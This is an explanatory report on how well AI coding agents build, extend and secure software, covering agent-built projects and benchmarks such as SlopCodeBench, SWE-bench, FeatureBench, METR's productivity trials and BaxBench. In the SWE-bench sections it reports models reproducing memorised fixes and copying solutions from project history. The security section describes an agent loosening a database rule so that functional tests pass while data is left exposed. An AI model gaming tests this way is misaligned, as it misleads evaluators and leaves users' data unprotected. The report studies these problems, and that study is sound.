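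The project also doesn't show that banning hand-written code is the fastest way to work. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary published on software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes the ban as a way to force the team to build a good environment for agents. It argues that such an environment should direct people's input to where it matters most, not necessarily eliminate it. An engineer who fixes a one-line mistake by hand may save time that day but leave its cause in place. The ban makes sense for an experiment designed to find those causes, but a team with a deadline might reasonably allow fixes by hand.

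The project continued after February. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026) reports that by the time the team had seven members, new engineers were making it faster within two weeks of joining. The title doesn't specify whether the 70 pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes) a week are per engineer or for the whole team. The whole team averaged about 70 a week over the first five months, but at January's rate seven engineers would merge at least 175 a week.

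### Claude Cowork in a week and a half

Anthropic made a similar claim in January 2026 about Claude Cowork, a tool that lets people who don't program give Claude office tasks, such as making a spreadsheet. Axios' *Anthropic's viral new work tool wrote itself* (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said "all" of Cowork was built with Claude Code. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code* quotes him as saying that "pretty much" all of the code was written with Claude Code.

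Felix Rieseberg, a product manager at Anthropic, confirmed on a livestream covered by VentureBeat that the work took about a week and a half. That doesn't include the prototypes the team had already made and the ideas it had explored, according to The Decoder. Cowork is also built on top of Claude Code, so the agent that does the work for users already existed.

The two projects' speeds aren't comparable, because OpenAI's team spent its first six weeks making an empty repository usable for agents, while Anthropic's could put a simpler interface on a mature product. The headline that Cowork "wrote itself" exaggerates, since Axios describes people guiding the work.

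### Why 90% of the code isn't 90% of the work

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged across Anthropic, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. In October, Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports its newer figures, including that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September.

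| Period | Share written by Claude | What the share counts | Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged lines | About the same |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged lines | 8 times (April to June) |
| September 2026 | Over 90% | "Contributions" | Over 45 times (July to September) |

The last two rows may not be comparable. The prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a set of changes. It also doesn't say how much of Claude's code people altered before using it, and it warns that outsiders haven't verified several of the company's internal measures. The 80% figure from May covered only code merged for production, while Anthropic's leaders had publicly put Claude's share at 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code.

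According to the prospectus, engineers increasingly "direct and review" Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. Some no longer write any code by hand. By June 2026, Cherny hadn't done so for eight months, according to *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

However, the share of code an agent writes doesn't measure its autonomy, which is how much it can do without a person's help. Codex wrote 100% of the code in OpenAI's project from the first day, but the amount of human help it needed fell sharply. At first, Lopopolo had to break every feature into small pieces and worked ten times slower than by hand. Later, Codex could finish some changes from a single prompt.

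The share can also rise without people writing less. If an engineer types 100 lines a day and Claude writes 900, Claude's share is 90%. If Claude then writes 9,900 lines a day while the engineer still types 100, its share rises to 99%.

Anthropic says that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. When it surveyed 130 research staff in March 2026, the typical respondent estimated getting about four times as much done with its best model as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

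Reviewing all this code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic too. Claude now checks every proposed change before it can be merged. The company tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that had got past human reviewers and caused incidents on its claude.ai website.

Anthropic has also tried to estimate autonomy directly. iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude takes part in more than 90% of the company's research and development, but reaches the autonomy level "AL4" in only 26% of the tasks involved in creating new models. ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026) describes these as tasks Claude does by itself and gives the February figure as 0%. The tasks include research as well as programming, so the 26% isn't directly comparable to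 the share of code.

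## Extending a program the agent wrote

OpenAI's engineers spent their Fridays cleaning up because Codex kept building on its own earlier code. Most greenfield benchmarks can't detect that problem because they grade only the first version. In 2026, several new benchmarks began requiring agents to make one change after another.

### The third requirement

One of these benchmarks, *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), includes a task in which the agent builds a command-line tool for searching source code. The requirements come in five stages. At the first stage, the tool has to find exact words or simple text patterns in Python files, and the easiest design treats each file as plain text. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++ files, which a text search can also handle.

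The third stage adds patterns such as `print($X)`, where `$X` stands for any single piece of code. In `print(max(a, b))`, `$X` has to match `max(a, b)`. A text search that stops at the first closing bracket returns `max(a, b`, and one that stops at the last bracket on the line may include a second command. To find the matching bracket, the tool has to parse the code into a tree, and each language needs its own parser. A program built around text search therefore needs a second search method or a rewrite. The fifth stage adds Go, Rust and Java, which takes much more work if the program handles languages in ten places instead of one.

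Both designs pass every test at the first stage. The text search is a reasonable choice at that point, because the agent hasn't been given the later requirements and a parser would be unnecessary if nobody asked for the third feature.

### 36 problems in 196 stages

SlopCodeBench has 36 problems with three to eight stages each. At each stage, the agent gets the new requirements and the files from its previous stage, but no record of its earlier conversation. The specification describes only what the program accepts and returns, so the agent chooses the structure. The agent never sees the tests or its results. Orlanski and colleagues dropped any problem that frontier agents could solve in one go, so the low scores are partly by design.

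A stage counts as solved only if the program passes all the tests for that stage and every earlier stage. GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, solving 29 of 196 stages (14.8%). No model solved every stage of any problem.

Under this rule, an agent that misses one unusual case at the first stage also fails every later stage, unless it happens to fix the mistake. When Orlanski and colleagues ignored the tests from earlier stages, GPT-5.5's score rose to 28.1%. The model passed the core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows, at 66.8% of stages.

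Across all models, the share of stages that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. That drop alone doesn't show that the code became harder to change, because later requirements can be more difficult, and an agent that crashed partway through a problem scored zero on all its remaining stages.

### Does the code get worse?

Orlanski and colleagues measured the code in two ways. "Erosion" is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. They first give each function f a weight:

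mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

SLOC is the number of lines in the function. CC is its cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of points where the code can branch, plus one. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a CC of 25, and ten functions of 16 lines with a CC of 5. The large function has a mass of 250 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 250/450, or 0.56.

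"Verbosity" is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns considered wasteful, such as a variable used only once.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used a standard Python tool to read the user's options. By the eighth and last stage, the function had 240 lines and its cyclomatic complexity had risen from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced the standard tool with its own loop, writing out the same two branches for each of seven options.

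For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects, using up to 30 commits from each project's history.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Increase in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Increase in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |

Human projects also get worse with age. Verbosity rose in 68% of them, slightly less often than for agents, but much more slowly. The exact ratios between the agent and human rates mean little, because a step is a whole set of new requirements for an agent and the gap between two sampled commits for a human project. The verbosity score is also somewhat biased against agents, since its list of wasteful patterns draws partly on code written by agents. Duplication is sometimes deliberate. Hugging Face's Transformers library scores 0.45 for verbosity,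 slightly above the average for agents, because it keeps a separate copy of similar code for each family of models.

Erosion doesn't have the pattern list's bias, and it shows a twofold gap. So the claim that agents' code gets worse with repeated changes is well supported, at least for Python programs of this size and agents not asked to write clean code.

### Asking for cleaner code

In the standard runs, Orlanski and colleagues told agents only to solve the problem. In a second set of runs, they told three models to avoid very large functions, heavy nesting, needless checks and other common faults.

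| Model | Instructions | Stages solved | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Standard | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Write clean code | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | Write clean code | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | Write clean code | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |

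The instructions improved the code substantially. GPT-5.5's erosion fell well below the human average of 0.34, and its verbosity came close to the human average of 0.19. But mostly the agents' code was better at the start and then got worse as before. Only GPT-5.4's code improved between the first stage and the last.

None of the three models solved more stages. GPT-5.5 solved 11 fewer, though a few early mistakes can cause a drop of that size under the strict rule. The instructions may also have hurt the results somewhat, because they discouraged "extra defensive checks" and some of the hidden tests check how the program handles errors.

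Telling the agent to plan first, write a simple solution and then tidy it up had a similar but weaker effect on quality. It didn't raise the number of solved stages either.

### Additions and first builds of web applications

*ViBench*, from the app-building company Replit and its partners, compares building a web application with adding to an existing one, across 15 applications. When adding to an application, the agent starts from either a reference codebase or one it built earlier, according to ZenML's summary of a talk about Replit's work. A browser agent then tests the result as a user would. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass@1, at 46%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 42%.

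Adding a feature to the reference codebase was easier than building an application from scratch. When the models had to extend their own applications, seven of the nine did worse, and complete failures became much more common. The difficulty therefore comes from the code the agent has to build on, not from adding features in itself.

Vibe Code Bench 1-100, a companion to the benchmark of one-page descriptions, gives a model a working web application and a long series of requests that depend on each other. The model has to add each feature without breaking the earlier ones. The table compares the first scores Vals AI published for this benchmark with the same models' scores for first builds. The first-build scores come from Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), which regraded the old applications more strictly. Every substep of a workflow now has to pass, as in 1-100. The regrading lowered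 Claude Fable 5.2's score from 93.8% to 83.5%.

| Model | First builds | Series of additions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.7% | 28.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.5% | 27.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 76.6% | 20.4% |

The fall looks dramatic, but much of it could come from the scoring. On a first build, a model that gets one feature wrong still earns credit for the others. In the series, a run seems to end at the first failure. Suppose each series has n requests, the model has a chance p of handling each one, and the score is the share it completes before it fails. The average score is then:

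(p + p² + … + pⁿ) / n

With ten requests and a 75% chance at each, this comes to 28%. A model could therefore be just as good at additions as at first builds and still get the scores in the table. Real series may be longer or shorter, so this is only an illustration.

Models failed to deliver the new feature more often than they broke an old one. Among the failures that ended a run, 61% involved only the new request, 14% only a regression, and 25% both. Some of the requests were ambiguous, so Vals AI later rewrote them and released version 1.1.

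### Does messy code cause the later failures?

The evidence that declining code quality makes agents fail is much weaker than the evidence for the decline itself. In SlopCodeBench, a program's erosion at one stage had almost no correlation with its test pass rate at the next (−0.02). The program's length was a better predictor (−0.21), but that may be because harder problems require longer programs.

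Clean-code instructions cut GPT-5.5's erosion by more than half, but the model did not solve more stages, which also suggests that erosion was not causing many of the failures. However, the programs had at most eight stages and may have been too small for bad structure to do much damage. Carlini's compiler agents had trouble with regressions only late in the project, when the code was far longer than anything in SlopCodeBench.

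In ViBench, models did better with the reference code than with their own. This seems to support a causal link, but an agent's own application can contain bugs as well as bad structure. If its login page doesn't work, a new feature behind the login will fail however tidy the code is. A cleaner experiment would give the same agent the same requests for two versions of a program that behave identically, one tidy and one messy.

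### Newer models

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, had results for several later models by November 2026.

| Model and reasoning effort | Stages solved | Ignoring earlier stages' tests | Core tests only | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
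| Claude Opus 5.5, xhigh | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra, xhigh | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |

GPT-6 Astra's verbosity is below the human average, but its erosion is still well above it. Erosion also depends a good deal on the effort setting. At "medium", Astra's was 0.70, hardly better than that of the models of early 2026. The leaderboard doesn't list the instructions for each run, and instructions alone can change these scores substantially. The leaderboard's separate figures for wasteful and duplicated lines don't match its verbosity scores, so small differences in verbosity deserve little weight.

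The number of solved stages has risen little compared with how much the same models improved on other benchmarks. NL2Repo-Bench had a similar plateau, possibly for a similar reason. SlopCodeBench requires agents to infer unstated edge cases from the specification, and a single unreasonable test of such a case would keep every model from solving that stage. Orlanski and colleagues did check the tests against the specifications, so this is only a possibility.

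Progress on web applications has been much faster. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents build 17 products through 241 feature requests, about 14 per product. A browser agent tests each product only when it is finished, and every test has to pass. Across three releases of one model family, pass@1 on the public products rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost per build fell by more than half.

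The three strongest models in ViBench 2.0 passed up to 98% of the individual test plans but delivered a fully working product at most 65% of the time. Each product had an average of 32 plans, so scattered small faults would produce about that gap. *EvoWeb* (2026), which gave agents 320 requests across 32 web applications, found that they still couldn't extend their applications reliably. One difficulty was that a new feature could work by itself but fail when it had to use an older one.

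### If only agents read the code

An agent can read a 240-line function in a single step, so a structural fault that would annoy a person might not hinder the agent. For a program that only agents maintain, the useful questions are whether bad structure makes changes fail and whether it makes them more expensive.

In SlopCodeBench, the average stage cost 2.2 times as much at the end of a problem as at the start. The cost of the next stage correlated weakly with erosion (0.17) and much more strongly with the program's length (0.50). This makes sense, because every line an agent reads adds to the cost. An extra dollar or two per change hardly matters for a small tool, but unnecessary code could become a serious expense in a codebase of a million lines.

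The best practical example comes from OpenAI's team, which found daily clean-ups worthwhile even though people read only a sample of the code. This is one team's judgement rather than a measurement. Lin's long and short versions of SQLite passed the same tests, so researchers could measure how much the extra code hinders further development by giving one agent the same new features to add to each version.

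## Changing code that people wrote

Much professional programming involves changing software that other people wrote. Many people think AI models are worse at this than at starting something new. This is plausible, because an established project contains years of decisions that a newcomer has to learn, and a careless change can break features people rely on.

In late 2025, models scored much higher on a benchmark for fixing existing code than on one for building new libraries. Claude Opus 4.5 resolved at least 74% of the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, while no model completed more than five of the 104 libraries in NL2Repo-Bench. But the average SWE-bench fix is about 33 lines long, and a library can have thousands. A fairer comparison needs tasks that change existing code and are closer in size to a new project. Researchers published several in 2026.

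### A two-line fix to Django

Each SWE-bench task comes from a problem that people reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code as it was before the fix. One report concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites, whose login code queried the database even when it received no username. The developers fixed this by adding two lines that end the login attempt if the username or password is missing.

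The agent's change must then pass two sets of hidden tests, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. To catch regressions, the second set contains tests that pass on the old code and should still pass after the change.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 original tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed clear and fair. The choice of projects is narrow. According to Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026), 850 of the original 2,294 tasks came from Django alone.

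| Period | Developer | Model | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Several | Best models of the time | 40% to 52% |
| Jul 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen3-Coder | 55.4% or 69.6%, depending on the set-up |
| Aug 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 74.9% |
| Nov 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% |
| Nov 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% or 80.9%, depending on the set-up |
| Dec 2025 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.0% |

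The first row is an estimate from METR (2026). The other rows come from record scores that OpenAI cites and a comparison in *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The set-ups differ, so only large gaps are meaningful. The record rose six points between August 2025 and February 2026, less than the difference between the two scores for Opus 4.5.

### Why OpenAI stopped using it

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would no longer report SWE-bench Verified scores. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, it had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they found.

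The engineers found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of all the tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. For example, one task asks for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, and the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so an otherwise correct solution fails if it uses a different one. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One such task is based on a change to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three bugs. The description covers only the third bug, but the tests cover all three. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

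OpenAI also found contamination. It used GPT-5 to question three models about the tasks for up to 15 turns each, and all three could reproduce details of some original fixes. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix to Django, including the line numbers, when given only the task's ID. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included an option that Django added in a later version. The tests required that option, but the task description did not.

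The two problems make high scores hard to interpret. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty, so an agent that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. By June 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had reached 95.5%, according to R&D World (2026), so it must have passed at least about 60 of the faulty tasks. It could have passed some by guessing what the tests required, but it probably passed many from memory.

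OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. Some faults make tasks easier, because tests that check too little let incomplete fixes pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' saved history.

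### Adding features and whole versions

FeatureBench, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei, came out in February 2026. Zhou and colleagues take a working Python project and run the tests for one of its features, recording which functions call which. They then cut out the code that only this feature needs and confirm that the rest of the project still works. The agent has to write the missing feature. Its instructions include the exact names and arguments that the tests use, which avoids the problem with the pylint task.

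The 200 tasks are much larger than those in SWE-bench. When the agent works in the existing project, the original feature averages 790 lines across about 16 files, and 63 tests check it. GPT-5.1-Codex resolved 12.5% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 11.0%. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Coder each resolved between 3.5% and 5.5%. GPT-5.1-Codex ran at medium reasoning effort and Gemini 3 Pro at low, so both could probably have done better.

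Opus 4.5 resolved 5.2% of the FeatureBench tasks that come from the same projects as SWE-bench, compared with 74.4% of SWE-bench Verified, so the projects can't explain its low score on FeatureBench. The size of the change and the number of tests are more likely reasons, since Opus 4.5 passed 43% of the individual tests across all of FeatureBench.

Opus 4.5's most common error was using a name that its code hadn't defined or imported. Zhou and colleagues also found that models often guessed how a function in another file worked instead of opening the file. When the researchers showed agents the tests on a sample of 30 tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex's score rose from 20% to 63% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 10% to 60%. Visible tests had also helped on NL2Repo-Bench, but less.

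Upgrading a project to its next version is a larger task still. *RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) gives an agent an old release of an open-source project, a list of what the next release should add, and two hours to do the work. The 115 upgrades come from 17 projects in five languages, and the median one changed about 3,700 lines in 51 files. Each upgrade has several separate targets, typically five, and the agent has to meet all of them to resolve the task.

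| Model | Upgrades fully resolved | Average share of targets met, weighted by complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.1% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.6% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.9% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.3% | 49% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 5.2% | 18% |

Scores on RoadmapBench are higher than on FeatureBench even though the changes are larger. This isn't evidence of progress, because the two benchmarks used different tasks, instructions, tests and models. Within RoadmapBench, larger upgrades were much harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved 43% of the upgrades that touched the fewest files and 8% of those that touched the most.

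The stronger models also made different kinds of mistakes. On most of the targets Opus 4.6 failed, its code ran but did the wrong thing. Seed-2.0-Pro more often produced code that didn't build, or left the feature out.

### Would the project accept the change?

Most established projects require a maintainer to approve each change, but the tests in these benchmarks leave this out. METR asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the main analysis, the maintainers reviewed only changes that had passed the automatic tests. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

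The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years earlier. They approved only 68% of these, so a rejection doesn't always mean a change is bad. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%. If the maintainers approved 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 points lower than on the automatic tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass those tests. Some rejected changes only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

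METR doesn't present this as a fixed limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and couldn't revise its work after a review, the way people usually do. Better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. The reviewers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks.

Newer models still lost many points when code quality counted toward the score. Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench reports a basic score and a "tasteful" one, which also counts a judge's view of the code and the design preferences for each task. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports the July 2026 scores below.

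| Model | Basic score | "Tasteful" score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 had the best basic score of the four and the worst "tasteful" score. A company that chose by basic score alone could pick the model whose code its reviewers would send back most often. Taste is partly subjective, though, so a different judge might rank the models differently.

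FrontierCode, a 2026 benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, grades code changes using hidden tests and criteria written by the projects' maintainers. An attempt that breaks any essential criterion scores zero, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. In LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*, Claude Opus 5.5 led on the 100 hardest tasks on 5 October 2026, with 54.6 points out of 100. This is an average quality score, not the percentage of changes that maintainers would accept. Claude Fable 5.2 came out a month later, and Cognition has since replaced version 1.1 with FrontierCode 2.0.

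### Slower with AI on projects they knew well

A model can be useful without finishing a task by itself. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 to measure how much AI helped people. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

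Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI than without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Before the trial, they expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%.

Becker and colleagues looked for the causes of the slowdown in screen recordings, interviews and comparisons between tasks. The slowdown was greater on tasks that the developers knew more about and needed less help with. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they accepted. They also said that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. These explanations are tentative, because the trial was too small to test each one separately.

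In August 2025, METR began a second trial of newer tools with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

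Both new ranges include the possibility of no change, and METR considers the data unreliable. By then, some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

This could hide a large benefit. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer submits only the second group, the trial will show that AI saves no time.

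METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers ran several agents at once, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken. Some never finished the tasks they had to do without AI. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its estimates are probably too low, but it can't say by how much.

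### Are new projects easier?

*ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) seems to offer a direct comparison between how well agents complete a project that someone else started and how well they create a whole project. Its 20 programming projects, taken from a website for computer science students, include both kinds. The table shows the average score out of 100 on the hidden tests for five of the 16 combinations of scaffold and model.

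| Scaffold and model | Completing a project | Creating a project |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 79 | 69 |
| Cursor, Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 71 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67 | 54 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Pro | 75 | 36 |
| GitHub Copilot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71 | 37 |

All 16 combinations did worse at creating projects than at completing them, but the two groups contain different problems. Students averaged 54 out of 100 on the "A+B Problem", one of the projects to complete, and 36 on a bookstore management system, one of those to create. The published averages imply that 15 projects were to be completed and only five created. With five projects and one run of each, a single complete failure can lower the average by 20 points. That may be why Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by two points in one scaffold and 39 in another. Most of the tasks are in C++, so the results may not apply to other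 languages.

A better comparison would use the same problem with and without existing code. FeatureBench comes closer, because in some of its tasks the agent has to build the feature without any of the project's code. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this is substantially harder. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code resolved 11.4% of the tasks with existing code and 8.8% of those without. But judging from the percentages, only 34 tasks had no existing code, so 8.8% is three tasks, and resolving a fourth would have made the score without existing code the higher one. DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly better without existing code, and it passed 33% of the individual tests in those tasks, compared with 21% in existing projects. These results are too mixed to show that either kind of task is harder.

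RoadmapBench has no tasks that start from an empty workspace, but some of its targets involve building a new component and others involve fixing a bug. On average, the models met 36% of the new-component targets and 64% of the bug-fix targets. New components probably require more code and more decisions, which would explain at least part of the gap. In ViBench, too, adding to a sound web application was easier than building one.

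The benchmarks therefore don't support the common view as a general rule. Existing code often seems to help when it is sound and the requirements are clear, because the agent can see how a feature should fit in and many of the decisions have already been made. The size of the change matters more than the age of the project. An agent that can fix two lines in Django may still fail to add 800 lines to it, and may find it easier to build a small new tool than to complete a large upgrade or write a large new library.

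The view is more convincing if "easier" means that AI saves people more work. In an established project, a change has to satisfy unwritten conventions and a reviewer, and the person using the AI may already know exactly what to do. A small new project has few conventions to break and no expert who already knows its code. Becker and colleagues note that their results are consistent with large time savings on such projects, but they didn't measure those savings. METR's second trial gives no clear support either. The newly recruited developers' projects included smaller and newer ones, yet their estimated time saving was smaller than that of the returning developers. The ranges are so wide, and so many tasks are missing, that this difference could easily be chance. A trial in which the same developers work on both new and established projects would be a much better test.

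## Security flaws in newly built applications

A program can pass every functional test and still be unsafe, because these tests check that permitted actions work. Security depends on the program refusing certain actions, which specifications rarely list.

Suppose a dentist asks an agent for a website where patients can book appointments. When a patient signs in, her page requests the appointments stored under her patient number. The dentist tries a few bookings and cancellations, and everything works. But the database doesn't check whether a request comes from the patient whose number it contains, so a stranger can get a patient's appointments by sending the same request with that patient's number. Nobody who uses the site as intended would notice the flaw.

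A security test sends a request that the application should refuse. In this case, the test would sign in as one patient and request another's appointments, and the application would pass only if the database refused. Such a test can prove that a flaw exists but not that there are none, because attackers can try an almost unlimited number of things. Security scores are therefore upper limits on how secure the applications are.

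Fixing a functional failure can create a security flaw. In Vibe Code Bench, many workflows failed because a database rule blocked legitimate users. An agent can fix that by loosening the rule, but if it loosens the rule too much, the application passes the functional tests while leaving its data open to everyone. A program that does nothing, on the other hand, passes every security test. Benchmarks therefore usually count a program as a success only if it passes both the functional and the security tests.

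### BaxBench and its successor

BaxBench, a benchmark from early 2025, tests models on writing complete back ends, the parts of web applications that run on a server, store data and answer requests. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 frameworks (toolkits for writing back ends) across six programming languages. According to *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), security experts wrote functional tests and working attacks for each scenario. The tests mostly send requests to the finished program, so the same tests work in any language.

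The attacks look for several classes of flaw, including these:

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Injection | The program runs part of a user's input as a command |
| Path traversal | A request for one file can reach files outside the permitted folder |
| Faulty access control | A user can see or change data that belongs to someone else |
| Poorly protected passwords | The program stores passwords in a readable or weakly protected form |

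In the first results, OpenAI's o1 produced working code on 62% of the tasks, the most of any model. On average, attacks succeeded against around half of each model's working programs.

Von Arx and colleagues then built a successor, AutoBaxBench, with 40 new scenarios. GPT-5 wrote the specifications, tests and attacks. To check an attack, the system made two versions of a program, one with the flaw and one without, and kept the attack only if its result differed between the two. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on both benchmarks. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

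| Tasks | Scenarios | Requests the program must handle (average) | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | 28 | 1.9 | 81% | 60% | 26% |
| AutoBaxBench, easy | 10 | 1 | 81% | 36% | 56% |
| AutoBaxBench, medium | 20 | 3 | 84% | 40% | 52% |
| AutoBaxBench, hard | 10 | 5 | 83% | 25% | 70% |

On BaxBench, security seems to have improved at least as fast as functionality during 2025. The model's code was much less secure on the new scenarios, even though it worked about as often. Program size can't be the whole reason, because more than half of the working programs in the easy group were insecure, and those programs each handle only one kind of request.

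The attacks explain part of the difference. Von Arx and colleagues used GPT-5 to write new attacks for the original BaxBench scenarios, and these broke more than twice as many programs as the experts' attacks. For a service that converts zip files to text, for example, the experts had tested only for path traversal, while the new attacks also included injection. The new attacks missed 164 insecure programs that the experts' attacks had caught, mostly because they didn't check for readable passwords. Both sets therefore undercount insecure programs.

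The AutoBaxBench scores also show that security improved unevenly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro from November both wrote working and secure programs about 28% of the time. SecurityBrief Asia's *OpenAI AI models lead secure code generation as rivals stagnate* (2025) describes similarly uneven progress in a test by the security company Veracode. GPT-5 produced secure code on 70% of the 80 tasks, while other major developers' models had made little or no progress.

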